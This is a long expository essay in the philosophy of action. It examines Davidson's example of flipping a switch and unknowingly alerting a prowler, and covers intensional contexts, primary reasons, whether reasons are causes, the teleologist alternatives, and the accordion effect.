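# One act, several descriptions: why turning on a light and alerting an intruder can have different reasons

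## Events, descriptions and reasons

Philosophers of action study what distinguishes the things people do from the things that happen to them, and how people's reasons explain their actions. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and the American philosopher Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Both thought that a single action can be described in many ways, and that a person may do something intentionally under one description but not under another.

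The standard example comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, and it is not obvious how the same wish can both explain and fail to explain a single event.

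### Events and their descriptions

An event here is a particular happening with a time and a place. If the man turned on the light, he did so at a specific moment and in a specific way, such as with a fingertip or an elbow, whether or not anyone mentions these details. A description is a piece of language that picks out a few features of the event and leaves out the rest, so two people can describe the same event truly in almost entirely different words.

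A physical object can also have several descriptions. The seminar notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) give the example of a computer. If someone asks what the writer is typing on, the answer could be "the laptop" or "the computer on my desk", but both refer to the same machine. Anscombe and Davidson likewise take "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" to describe one action. Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, count several actions. The case of a poisoned king shows this disagreement more clearly than the light switch does.

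People often describe an event by its cause or its effect, which they seldom do with an object such as a laptop. Someone who calls an injury a burn, for example, is mentioning its cause. "Alerting the prowler" describes what the man did by its effect. That effect, the prowler's becoming alert, is a further event that happens to somebody else, and Davidson does not identify it with the flipping of the switch. He illustrates the distinction with a man who trips on a rug. If the man trips himself, he does something that causes him to trip, and his doing it is a separate event from the tripping.

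### Leibniz's law and intensional contexts

The trouble for the idea of one action under four descriptions comes from a principle about identity. Leibniz's law is the principle that if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. In symbols, with F standing for any property:

x = y → (Fx ↔ Fy)

Simons (1998), in *Identity of indiscernibles*, reports that philosophers widely accept Leibniz's law as a logical truth: if x and y are the same thing, they are alike in all respects. He adds that the name also refers to the converse, that things alike in all respects are one thing, which many have doubted and which plays no part here. In practice, people mostly use the law to infer from a difference that two things are distinct. If the burglar is left-handed and the suspect is not, the suspect is not the burglar.

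The same reasoning seems to show that the man performed two actions. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that was not why he alerted the prowler. So something is true of the flipping that is not true of the alerting, and by Leibniz's law they are two different things. Anyone who holds that there was only one action has to find a fault in this argument.

A parallel in the seminar notes shows that the argument may well be faulty. John believes that Cicero was a Roman and that Tully was a Greek. "Cicero" and "Tully" are names of the same man, so it would be a mistake to use Leibniz's law to argue from John's beliefs that there were two men. On one diagnosis, being believed by John to be a Roman belongs to a way John thinks about Cicero and is not a genuine property of Cicero himself.

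The mistake in such cases comes from a different principle, which resembles Leibniz's law but concerns words. According to this principle, if two names stand for the same thing, either can replace the other in any sentence without changing whether the sentence is true. Cartwright, in *Identity and Substitutivity*, calls this principle "simply false". The swap often works. Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly and does not know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. If "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman" in the report of her belief, a truth seems to become a falsehood.

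A place in a sentence is an intensional context if replacing a term there with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Otherwise, it is an extensional context. According to *Intensionality* (Christmas 1998), truth in an intensional context depends on how one talks about things as well as on which things they are. Verbs for physical actions usually create extensional contexts. For example, anyone who kicks Clark Kent kicks Superman, even if he doesn't know they are the same person. The textbook example of an intensional context is what follows "believes that."

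Swapping two names for the same person or thing can turn a true sentence false for different reasons. The painter Giorgione was also named Barbarelli, and "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, while the same sentence with "Barbarelli" is false. This is because "so" refers to whichever name comes before it. Failures in sentences about belief are harder to explain. Lois's ignorance explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but not how two true premises could lead anyone else to a false one. The German logician Gottlob Frege proposed that after "believes that" a name stands for its sense, roughly a way of presenting its bearer, rather than for the bearer. Others try to show that the swap only appears to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* concludes that, however these cases are explained, they are not counterexamples to Leibniz's law, which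 is about things and not about swapping their names. No one concludes from Lois's beliefs that Superman and Clark Kent are two people. Someone who holds that turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one action can likewise argue that having different reasons for them does not make them two, provided that talk of reasons and intentions works like talk of belief.

### Hamlet and Polonius

Davidson's best-known evidence that an act can be intentional under one description but not another comes from Shakespeare. Hamlet hears someone behind an arras, a wall hanging, and runs his sword through it. The man is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius.

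Hamlet killed the man behind the arras, and that man was Polonius, so Hamlet killed Polonius. Hamlet made one thrust and killed one man, and Davidson concludes that his killing of the man behind the arras is identical with his killing of Polonius. But if Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the arras, it does not follow that he intentionally killed Polonius. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, following Davidson and Anscombe, treats "intentionally" as a word that creates an intensional context.

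The sentence "Hamlet intentionally killed Polonius" is true on one reading, since Polonius is the man Hamlet meant to run through. On that reading, the name only identifies the victim, and any other name for him would do as well. But to understand Hamlet we need a stricter reading, on which the words after "intentionally" have to fit what he was trying to do, and "killed Polonius" does not fit.

Davidson concludes that it is a mistake to think of intentional actions as a class of events. Hamlet's single thrust was intentional under the description "killing the man behind the arras" but not under the description "killing Polonius". If being intentional were a feature of the event however it is described, as happening indoors is, the thrust would both have that feature and lack it.

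"Intensional" and "intentional" are easy to confuse because they differ by one letter and appear in the same sentences. "Intensional", with an s, is a term of logic that applies to words and sentences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the phrase "creature with a kidney" applies to exactly those animals that "creature with a heart" applies to, so the two phrases share an extension, but their intensions differ. "Intentional", with a t, describes what people do on purpose in everyday English. Philosophers also use "intentionality" for the mind's power to be about things. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, the source of the idea of aiming at a target. A belief about the planet Venus has intentionality in this sense even if the believer doesn't intend to do anything about it.

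A sentence can be intensional without being about anyone's purposes. It is a necessary truth that nine is greater than seven. There were nine planets when philosophers devised this example, but it was never a necessary truth that the number of planets is greater than seven. In his essay "Agency", Davidson calls this logical feature "intentionality", though others spell it "intensionality".

### Reasons, and causes that are not reasons

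"Reason" also has more than one meaning. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anybody acts on it. The consideration a person acted on is their motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it. That may also be her reason, but if she is corrupt, her reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

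Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he thinks she is unfaithful. He acts for a reason of his own, but there was no reason to kill her, since she is faithful and infidelity would hardly have favoured murder anyway. Philosophers disagree about what an agent's own reason is. Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude and a belief. Most philosophers now reject this, partly because Othello, when deciding what to do, thinks about Desdemona's supposed infidelity and not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy added that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that what favours an act is a fact about the situation and hardly ever a state of the agent's mind. The alternative to Davidson's view also has a problem when the agent is wrong, because it sounds odd to say that a man's reason for hurrying was that the shop was about to close when it was not.

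The light-switch case works the same way whether the man's reason is his wish for light or the fact that the room is dark. Either one is a reason for flipping the switch and has nothing to do with a prowler. Davidson uses "rationalize" to mean explaining an act by the agent's own reason, without implying that the reason is a false excuse.

A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either want would make sense of the trip, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson held that the haircut is Larry's reason because his desire for one, together with his belief that he could get it from Gus, caused him to go. Some opponents appeal instead to the fact that Larry would have gone without the prospect of soda but would have stayed at home without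 the prospect of a haircut. They deny that such facts depend on causal relations between states of mind and movements of the body. The dispute is still open, though Davidson's causal answer has more supporters.

Even if reasons are causes, not every cause of what someone does is a reason. If a neighbour at the table jogs a man's arm and he spills his coffee, the jog causes the spill but is nobody's reason for it. Davidson describes a harder case, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief could have been his reason for letting go, and they did cause the loosening, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it is a problem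 for any simple definition of intentional action as behaviour caused by the right mental states.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen outcomes

Reasons also help to distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from those he only foresees. Suppose a man vacuums his house early in the morning, both to clean it and to annoy the inconsiderate neighbour on one side. He knows that the noise will also disturb the considerate neighbour on the other side, and he is sorry about it, but he goes ahead. He intends the clean house and the first neighbour's annoyance. He also intends the noise, since an outcome counts as intended even if the agent seeks it only as a means. He foresees the second neighbour's disturbance but does not intend it. He may even have weighed it as a reason against vacuuming, in which case it entered his deliberation without being a reason for which he acted.

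Agents do not foresee some other outcomes at all, such as the prowler's alarm. Judith Thomson imagined a more drastic case in which flipping a light switch when you get home will, by an extraordinary coincidence, cause a small lightning flash in your neighbour's house and burn the neighbour badly. Nobody could have foreseen this, but Thomson held that you still ought not to flip the switch. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, and some reply that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if you know it or are in a position to know it. Another response is that you ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but may flip it relative to what you know. This seems right, since advice depends on the facts, while blame depends on what the agent could see. The burn is not part of your own reason for flipping the switch on either account.

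A "side-effect" is any outcome of an act that the agent sought neither as an end nor as a means, such as the considerate neighbour's lost sleep or the prowler's alarm. Each side-effect supplies another description of what the agent did: he disturbed the neighbour, or he alerted the prowler. If he had no idea that the outcome would occur, it is easy to agree that his act was not intentional under that description. It is harder to agree if he did know. Some would say that the man with the vacuum cleaner disturbed his considerate neighbour intentionally, because he knew he was doing it, and others that he did it knowingly but not intentionally.

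## Turning on a light and alerting a prowler

Unlike the man with the vacuum cleaner, the man who flips the switch has no idea that anyone is there to be disturbed. The example comes from section II of Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which argues more broadly that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. Both that claim and his treatment of the light switch rest on his account of what a reason is.

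### The primary reason

To explain why someone did something, we have to say what about the act appealed to him. Davidson therefore holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") to acts of some kind and believes that his own act is of that kind. This attitude and belief together are the agent's primary reason. The man at the switch wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

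Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes and passing whims. A person can have a pro attitude toward an act without judging it worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks it would be a good idea, even as he gives in. When people explain an action, they usually need to mention only the pro attitude or the belief, not both. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because this will stop the mainsail from backing need not add that he wants to stop it.

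The attitude has to be general, and wanting to turn on the light is general enough, although "I wanted to turn on the light" can sound as though the man wanted the very event that "I turned on the light" reports. People often want to turn on a light and find that the bulb is dead, so the wish can exist without any such event. The wish also didn't require the exact moment or manner in which the event took place. Flipping the switch a second later with the other hand would have satisfied it equally well.

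Davidson then states a condition on primary reasons, which he labels C1. In slightly different words, it is this:

For R to be a primary reason why an agent did A under the description d, R must be made up of

- the agent's pro attitude to actions with some property F, and
- the agent's belief that A, under the description d, has F.

Let A be what the man did with his hand, and let F be the property of turning on the light. If d is "flipping the switch", he meets C1's requirements because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. If d is "alerting the prowler", he lacks the required belief, since he has no beliefs about alerting a prowler. His wish for light therefore does not rationalize his alerting the prowler.

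Davidson adds, without saying why, that the wish to turn on the light does not rationalize the man's illuminating the room either. This is more surprising, since the man surely knew that he was lighting up the room. C1 does not clearly rule out this rationalization, because he may well have believed that in illuminating the room he would be turning on the light. The most likely explanation is that he flipped the switch to turn on the light, and turned on the light to illuminate the room. Saying that he lit up the room because he wanted to turn on the light reverses the means and the end, unless he was testing a new bulb. A better answer would mention something that a lit room is good for, such as finding his keys. So he may have illuminated the room intentionally and for a good reason other than this wish, whereas he had no reason for alerting the prowler.

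### The substitution argument

C1 mentions a description because of what happens if we leave it out. Suppose that "flipping the switch" is a plain term for an event, which any other term for the same event could replace. We could then argue:

1. The man's reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light.
2. His flipping the switch was identical with his alerting the prowler.
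3. Therefore, his reason for alerting the prowler was that he wanted to turn on the light.

The first premise is true, but the conclusion is false. Philosophers who count several actions here reject the identity claim, while Davidson accepts it and rejects the substitution. On his view, the words "flipping the switch" both pick out an event and describe it in the way that lets the wish explain it, so the explanation may fail if the same event is described differently.

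This argument assumes the identity and doesn't support it, since anyone who counts two actions also avoids the false conclusion. Davidson supports it elsewhere, for instance by considering excuses. In his essay "The Individuation of Events", Cedric deliberately burns a scrap of paper without knowing that it is a valuable document. He has an excuse for burning the document, because he meant only to burn a scrap. Davidson thinks this excuse works only because burning the scrap and burning the document were the same act.

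He also weakened the wording of his claim. The online reading thread *Davidson* quotes the 1963 version, in which the speaker says of the flipping, the lighting and the rest that "I do not do four things, but only one". In the collected essays this became "I need not have done four things", which means only that nothing in the story requires more than one action. The weaker wording suits a paper that contains no argument for the identity. In his introduction to the essays, Davidson recalled that he had talked "glibly" in 1963 of two descriptions of one action. But he still treated the identity of the flipping with the alerting as a fact in the reprint's substitution argument, so he had not abandoned the claim.

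Some people will object that alerting the prowler was not an action, since the man did not do it intentionally. Davidson replies in a footnote that even if we don't call it an action, it does not follow that the alerting was different from the flipping. It may be the flipping described by its outcome, which is an example of what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect.

Davidson calls the position after "his reason for" *quasi*-intensional. As after "believes that", the choice of description matters. But a belief can be about something that never happened, whereas someone can have had a reason for which he flipped the switch only if he flipped it. The description therefore has to refer to a real act as well as present it in the right way. Davidson compares the sentence "George IV knew the author of *Waverley* wrote *Waverley*". It can be true only if *Waverley* had an author, since nobody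 can know a falsehood. Yet replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott" may make the sentence false, even though Scott was the author.

A case from a contributor to *Davidson* shows why this second requirement matters. A nervous householder flips the switch to scare away burglars, but there are none. The contributor objects that the householder's reason would then be a cause without an effect, but its effect is the flipping of the switch. His wish to scare burglars explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not explain his scaring burglars, since he scared nobody.

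### Two reasons for one movement

Now suppose the man has seen the prowler through the window. He still wants to turn on the light, but he also wants to scare the prowler off, and he believes the prowler will run if he sees a light and realizes somebody is home. He flips the switch once, for both reasons.

| What he did, as described | Does his wish for light explain it? | Does his wish to scare the prowler explain it? |
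|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | Yes | Yes |
| Turning on the light | Only in that he did it because he wanted to | Yes |
| Illuminating the room | No | Yes |
| Alerting the prowler | No | Yes |

The wish to scare the prowler explains the act under all four descriptions, because each describes a step towards scaring him. The man now alerts the prowler intentionally, which he did not do when he thought he was alone. His wish for light still does not explain the alerting, because alerting a prowler is not a way of getting light, but he has acquired a second primary reason that does. One movement of the hand can therefore have two reasons, and one of them may explain it under a description that the other does not.

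In another version of the case, the man sees the prowler, would be glad to be rid of him and knows that the light will drive him away, but flips the switch only because he wants to read. He has the same want and belief as the man who acts for both reasons, and C1 is satisfied just as fully, but getting rid of the prowler is not why he flips the switch. If he would instead prefer that the prowler did not notice, the warning is a side-effect, like the considerate neighbour's lost sleep.

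### Must the reason be a cause?

Davidson answers by adding a condition, C2, that a primary reason for an action is its cause. The man who flips the switch only to read has two primary reasons available to him, but only the one about reading causes him to flip it. Likewise, Larry's desire for a haircut, not a cream soda, causes his trip to the barber.

When Davidson wrote, many philosophers denied that reasons are causes. A. I. Melden, discussing a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn, held that we explain the movement by seeing it as signalling. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the act and puts it into a familiar pattern. But the pattern might fit without explaining the act. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and knows how to do it, yet he may have raised his arm to wave to a friend. We still have to say what it means for him to have raised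 it *because* he ought to signal.

People can be wrong about which reason moved them. Davidson's example is a poisoner who wants both to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may believe he acted from the kinder motive and be mistaken. Both motives justify the poisoning from his point of view, so his mistake must be about something other than justification.

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the main argument for C2 is that there is no real alternative to it. Davidson similarly says that, failing a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for a scheme like his is that it alone promises to account for the connection between reasons and actions. A good alternative would therefore weaken the argument. C1 and C2 together also don't amount to a definition, since the climber whose want unnerves him into letting go meets both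 conditions but does not let go intentionally.

Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, agrees with Davidson that an explanation of an act should tell us why the agent in fact acted, not just list what counted in favour of acting. But she doubts that this shows the relation between reason and act to be causal, unless every explanation of something that happens is causal. On her own account, an agent who acts for a reason takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby forms an intention, and carries it out. The original light-switch case fits this account neatly, because the man settled the question of whether to flip the switch, while the question of whether to alert a prowler never came up. Hieronymi leaves open whether settling a question causes anything, and she allows that some readers will think her account explains little until its parts are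 explained.

Davidson held both that explanations by reasons are causal explanations and that reasons are mental states that cause actions. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates these claims. On her view, when someone waters plants at dusk, their reason is the fact that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, not a state of mind. Some philosophers accept Davidson's argument that the "because" in these explanations is causal but deny that the reason itself is a cause. The argument about the two motives supports the causal "because" but does not settle what sort of thing a reason is.

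Teleologists such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon deny that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. They hold that we explain an action by the goal the agent directed it at, and that "in order to" does not reduce to any statement about causes. According to Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, Sehon also denies that reasons cause actions, whereas Wilson has hinted that they may. *Anscombe's and von Wright's Non-Causalist Response to Davidson's Challenge* notes that Davidson's explanations also have a teleological form, since they mention an aim and a belief that the act will serve it. According to the lecture notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Davidson could accept Wilson's statement that people act intentionally when they act in order to do something, and then analyse "in order to" in causal terms.

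The teleologists need another way to tell the reason a man acted on from one that he merely had. Sehon uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. According to a review of his book *Free Will and Action Explanation*, his test is that if an agent did B in order to achieve goal G, then, other things equal, she would have done C instead if G had required C. The man who flips the switch only to read would have pulled a cord if the lamp had worked by one. If only a shout could have driven the prowler off, he would still have flipped the switch and would not have shouted. His action depends on what is needed to get light, so light was his goal.

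The test works less well when the agent cares about both goals. Suppose that the man wants the prowler gone and would have shouted if the light had not been enough. He knows that the light will be enough, gives the prowler no further thought and flips the switch so that he can read. The counterfactual is now true of both goals, though he acted for only one. Sehon's other two criteria, that the behaviour suits the goal and that the agent values the goal, do not help much here because both goals meet them. A teleologist could say that other things are not equal, but would then have to say which things, without mentioning the reason that moved the man. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, sees a stalemate in which teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations and causalists cannot say in causal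 terms what makes a causal chain deviant.

Causalists and teleologists also disagree about what makes the counterfactuals true. For a causalist, the man would have pulled the cord because his wish for light controls what his hand does. According to Capraru, Wilson instead takes it to be a fundamental fact about agency that people do not even try to do things that serve none of their objectives. Capraru finds this hard to believe, because rationality comes and goes for ordinary reasons. A man who has slept badly may eat the whole pie he was saving for his guests, then eat sensibly again after a good night's sleep. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, also think that causation consists in counterfactual dependence of roughly this kind. If they are right, a teleologist who appeals to such counterfactuals comes close to admitting that reasons are causes.

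Capraru concedes that the opponents of causalism have met Davidson's original challenge, and offers a different one. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons far better than by chance. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, but if they don't, it looks like an enormous coincidence. An opponent could suggest that some common cause produces both the reasons and the matching actions, but nobody has identified one. An opponent could also say that intentions cause actions and that people form intentions "in light of" their reasons, but then we can ask why the intentions match the reasons so well.

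This seems to me a stronger argument than the one from lack of alternatives, though it supports a slightly different conclusion. It shows that having reasons generally makes a causal difference to what people do, but not directly that causing the act is what makes one of the reader's two reasons *the* reason he flipped the switch. Capraru argues for that thesis separately. If something other than causation picked out the reason a person acts on, we would have to explain a further coincidence, that it always picked out the reason that was also the cause.

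### Causing an event and explaining it

If the man's wish for light caused him to flip the switch, and flipping the switch was alerting the prowler, then the wish caused the event that was the alerting. Davidson accepts this. Strictly, he thinks that a state such as a wish causes something only with the help of an event, such as the man's noticing that the room is dark. Call that event *w*, the flipping *f* and the alerting *a*:

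w caused f, and f = a, so w caused a.

This inference is valid although the substitution argument is not. In "Causal Relations" (1967), Davidson argues that "caused" stands for a relation between two particular events, much as "kicked" stands for a relation between two people. If one event caused another, it did so however the two are described. Suppose that page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe it caused. Then it is true that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, but nobody could learn from this why the catastrophe happened.

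Explanations relate statements or facts, and they depend on how we describe things. The hurricane explains the catastrophe when we call it a hurricane. Similarly, the man's wish for light caused the event that was the alerting, but "because he wanted to turn on the light" is a bad answer to "What was his reason for alerting the prowler?" because he had no reason for alerting him. We can still explain how he came to alert the prowler. He flipped the switch because he wanted light, and the prowler was near enough to see it. This explanation combines the man's reason for flipping the switch with a fact about the prowler that he didn't know.

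As Davidson points out, flipping the switch caused the light to go on. On the one-action view, the flipping did not cause the man's turning on the light, because the two are the same action and nothing causes itself.

Separating causation from explanation creates a difficulty for C2. Davidson thinks that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, but the law may describe them in neurological or physical terms and never mention wishes. *Functional Explanations* (2014) objects that if psychological descriptions play no part in the causal explanation of behaviour, it is hard to see how the fact that someone has a particular reason could cause what he does, even if the cause can be described psychologically. Calling the cause of the flipping a wish for light might then be like calling the cause of the catastrophe "the event reported on page 5". The description would identify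 the cause correctly, but the fact that the wish was for *light* would make no difference.

Davidson says we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any precise law about rocks and windows. Rough generalizations, such as that fragile things tend to break when struck hard, give us evidence that a law exists. This explains how we can know that the wish caused the flipping, but it does not show that the wish caused it because of what it was a wish for, which is what we wanted from the "because".

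### Explaining facts instead of events

One could also avoid the false conclusion about the alerting by denying that reasons explain events. On this view, the man's wish explains the fact that he flipped the switch, but not the different fact that he alerted the prowler. The substitution argument then fails even if there was only one event, because its first premise is about a fact rather than an event.

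Facts and events seem to be different kinds of thing. Williams (2020), in *Events in semantics*, compares saying that Obama commanded the U.S. military with saying that he commanded it for eight years. The two sentences can describe the same event but express different facts. In *What Events Are*, Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point about a sparrow that falls irregularly in a blustery wind. There is one fall, and irregularity is one of its features, but the fact that the sparrow falls is not the fact that it falls irregularly. Bennett adds that the fall, unlike the facts, has a position in space and time.

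Fred Dretske's work on contrast and emphasis, in "Contrastive Statements" (1972) and "Referring to Events" (1977), suggests that explanations can be even more selective. Suppose the man has wet hands and flips the switch with his elbow. If we ask why he *flipped the switch* with his elbow, the answer is that he wanted light. If we ask why he flipped the switch with his *elbow*, the answer is that his hands were wet. Both questions use the same words for the same event, but the difference in emphasis changes the alternative being considered, from leaving the switch alone to using a hand.

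C1 does not capture this difference. Under the description "flipping the switch with his elbow", the man believed that his act would turn on the light and keep his wet hands off the switch. He wanted both, so C1 lets both count as primary reasons under that description, without specifying which part of it each explains. Davidson could respond by choosing narrower descriptions, such as "flipping the switch" for one reason and "using an elbow rather than a hand" for the other. This probably works, but he would be conceding that a description has to isolate the aspect of the act we want to explain, sometimes by naming an alternative the man did not take. Contrast is also a problem for C2. Hieronymi mentions an argument by Jason Dickenson that Davidson's account cannot explain why an agent acted on only one of two reasons she recognized.

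Facts are less obviously suited to be causes. Davidson argues that if "caused it to be the case that" joined two sentences, it would have to join far too many. Suppose that a short circuit caused it to be the case that there was a fire, and consider this series:

1. There was a fire.
2. {x : x = x and there was a fire} = {x : x = x}
3. {x : x = x and Nero fiddled} = {x : x = x}
4. Nero fiddled.

Everything is identical with itself, so the set on the right contains everything. The set on the left in line 2 also contains everything if there was a fire, and nothing if there was not, so line 2 is logically equivalent to line 1. Line 3 only replaces one name of a set with another name of the same set, given that Nero fiddled, and line 4 is logically equivalent to line 3. If each of these swaps preserves truth, the short circuit caused it to be the case that Nero fiddled. Davidson concludes that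 causes and effects are events, which we name, and not facts, which we state in sentences.

Someone who believes in causation by facts can refuse one of the swaps. Bennett, for example, holds in his *Précis of Events and their Names* that we should analyse causation between events in terms of causation by facts. On his view, to say that an event caused something is to say that some part of a larger fact about the event was the right kind of condition for it, without saying which part. Statements about event causation are then true but less informative. In any case, the argument about Nero does not apply to *explanation* by facts, since Davidson himself denies that such swaps are safe after "explains the fact that". Davidson also discusses the claim that a collapse was caused not by the fact that a bolt gave way but by the fact that it gave way so suddenly, and suggests that "caused" in some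 such sentences means "causally explains".

So Davidson already agrees that explanations concern facts, at least in many cases, and the two diagnoses differ less about the light switch than they first appear to. How much they differ depends on when two sentences state the same fact. Suppose the switch by the door is the switch the landlord installed. If the fact that the man flipped the switch by the door is different from the fact that he flipped the switch the landlord installed, then facts are about as fine-grained as descriptions, and we can translate most of what Davidson says about an act under a description into talk about facts. If they are the same fact, the rival view adds a new claim, that what the wish explains can change with what we say the man did but never with how we refer to the switch. That claim seems right for the switch but is harder to defend for Hamlet. "He killed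 the man behind the arras" and "he killed Polonius" also differ only in how they refer to one man, yet Hamlet's reason explains the killing only under the first description.

If the rival diagnosis is right, and the wish explains one fact but not another, then its failure to explain the alerting doesn't show whether there was one action or two in the light-switch case, since the same two facts could hold of one event or of two. We would need other evidence to count the actions, such as Cedric's excuse, or when and where each act took place.

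## Spilling coffee and sinking the wrong ship

The man at the switch had no reason for alerting the prowler, but we still say that he alerted him. People do many things for which they have no reason, often without knowing it. Other things merely happen to them, such as contracting malaria or stumbling on the stairs. Davidson tries to explain the difference between doing something and having it happen to you in "Agency" (1971).

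Grammar does not settle whether a sentence reports an action. "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only the first reports something the speaker did. A few verbs do settle it, since nobody can cheat or lie without acting. But "he coughed", "he rolled out of bed" and "he turned on the light" could each report an action or an accident, and we need to know more about the occasion to tell which.

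### Three ways to spill coffee

"I spilled the coffee" can be true in three different situations. According to Davidson, the speaker spilled the coffee intentionally only if he meant to spill coffee. If he meant to spill what was in his cup but wrongly thought it was tea, spilling the coffee was still his action, though not an intentional one. If somebody jogged his hand, it was not his action at all.

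The man who thought he had tea spilled the contents of his cup on purpose. The contents were coffee, so spilling them was the same act as spilling the coffee. If somebody jogs his hand instead, the spilling is not intentional under any description.

Davidson treats mistakes the same way. Nobody can miscalculate a sum intentionally, since a person who deliberately writes down a wrong answer has not miscalculated. But miscalculating is still an action, because a miscalculation is a calculation, and people calculate on purpose.

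### The officer and the *Bismarck*

Suppose a naval officer torpedoes and sinks a ship that he thinks is the *Tirpitz* but is in fact the *Bismarck*. He sank the *Bismarck*, but not intentionally, just as Hamlet killed Polonius without intending to. Davidson's explanation is that sinking the *Bismarck* was the same act as the officer's attempt to sink the ship he took for the *Tirpitz*, which was intentional.

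Davidson generalizes from these cases: a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. We can put this a little more formally, with x for a person, e for an event and d for a description that is true of e:

x is the agent of e ↔ there is some d such that x did e intentionally under d

Now suppose that e and f are the same event. Any description true of e is then true of f, so if x did e intentionally under one of these descriptions, he did f intentionally under it too. Therefore, if x is the agent of e, he is also the agent of f. Being the agent of an event is extensional, meaning that it doesn't depend on how we describe the event, although doing something intentionally does. Similarly, whether Madrid is "to the north" depends on where you are, but whether it is north of somewhere does not.

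If the officer sank the ship in his sights, and that ship was the *Bismarck*, he sank the *Bismarck*. But if he intentionally sank the ship in his sights, it doesn't follow that he intentionally sank the *Bismarck*. This is why Davidson thinks there is a definite class of events that are actions, but no class of events that are intentional actions. It also explains why we can't tell whether knocking over a policeman is an action from the kind of event alone, since one man may knock one over with a deliberate shove and another by slipping on ice.

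Davidson was not entirely happy with this criterion, because it explains agency through intention, which he thought even more obscure. Alvarez and Hyman reject it in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998) and hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description. A possible example is a reader who drums his fingers on the table without noticing. He doesn't seem to be doing anything on purpose with his fingers, but he could stop at once if asked, which he couldn't do with a hiccup. Anyone who accepts Davidson's criterion has to say that the drumming is either not an action or intentional in some very thin sense.

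### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg observed that a description of what someone did can include more or fewer of its consequences. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Feinberg compared this to stretching and squeezing an accordion.

In Davidson's version of the accordion effect, "an agent causes what his actions cause". If the man moves his finger on purpose, and the movement flips the switch, turns on the light and alerts the prowler, then he did all of those things. Only the movement of his finger has to be intentional, and only under some description, so we cannot tell from the effect which of the other things he did on purpose. Davidson imagines someone who says "your bat is on hackwards" and offends his companion. He did both things, but he may not have intended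 either.

Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, explains that Feinberg's own version was narrower. Following Michael Bratman's analysis, he reports that Feinberg required a specific verb for causing the outcome, as "kill" is for causing death. A driver who runs a stop light may cause an accident, but there is no verb "to accident". Even an existing verb may not fit when the outcome is another person's action, since getting someone to move his finger is not moving his finger. Davidson acknowledges this problem in a footnote. If Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, though he may have caused Clifford's death.

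Fockner thinks Davidson's and Feinberg's versions differ only in direction. Davidson starts with an act and adds its consequences. Feinberg wanted to show that saying what somebody did is often a way of holding him responsible, so he started with verbs such as "kill" and looked for the causation they imply. A sentence that already contained "caused" would state the causation outright. The difference does not matter in the prowler example, because "alert" already means "make someone alert".

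In another of Davidson's stories, the officer presses a button, thinking it will ring for a steward to bring him tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The accordion effect applies, so the officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave instead makes him lose his balance and fall against the button, the torpedo still sinks the ship, but he is not the agent of the sinking. He does nothing intentionally in falling, so there is no action of his to which we could add the consequences.

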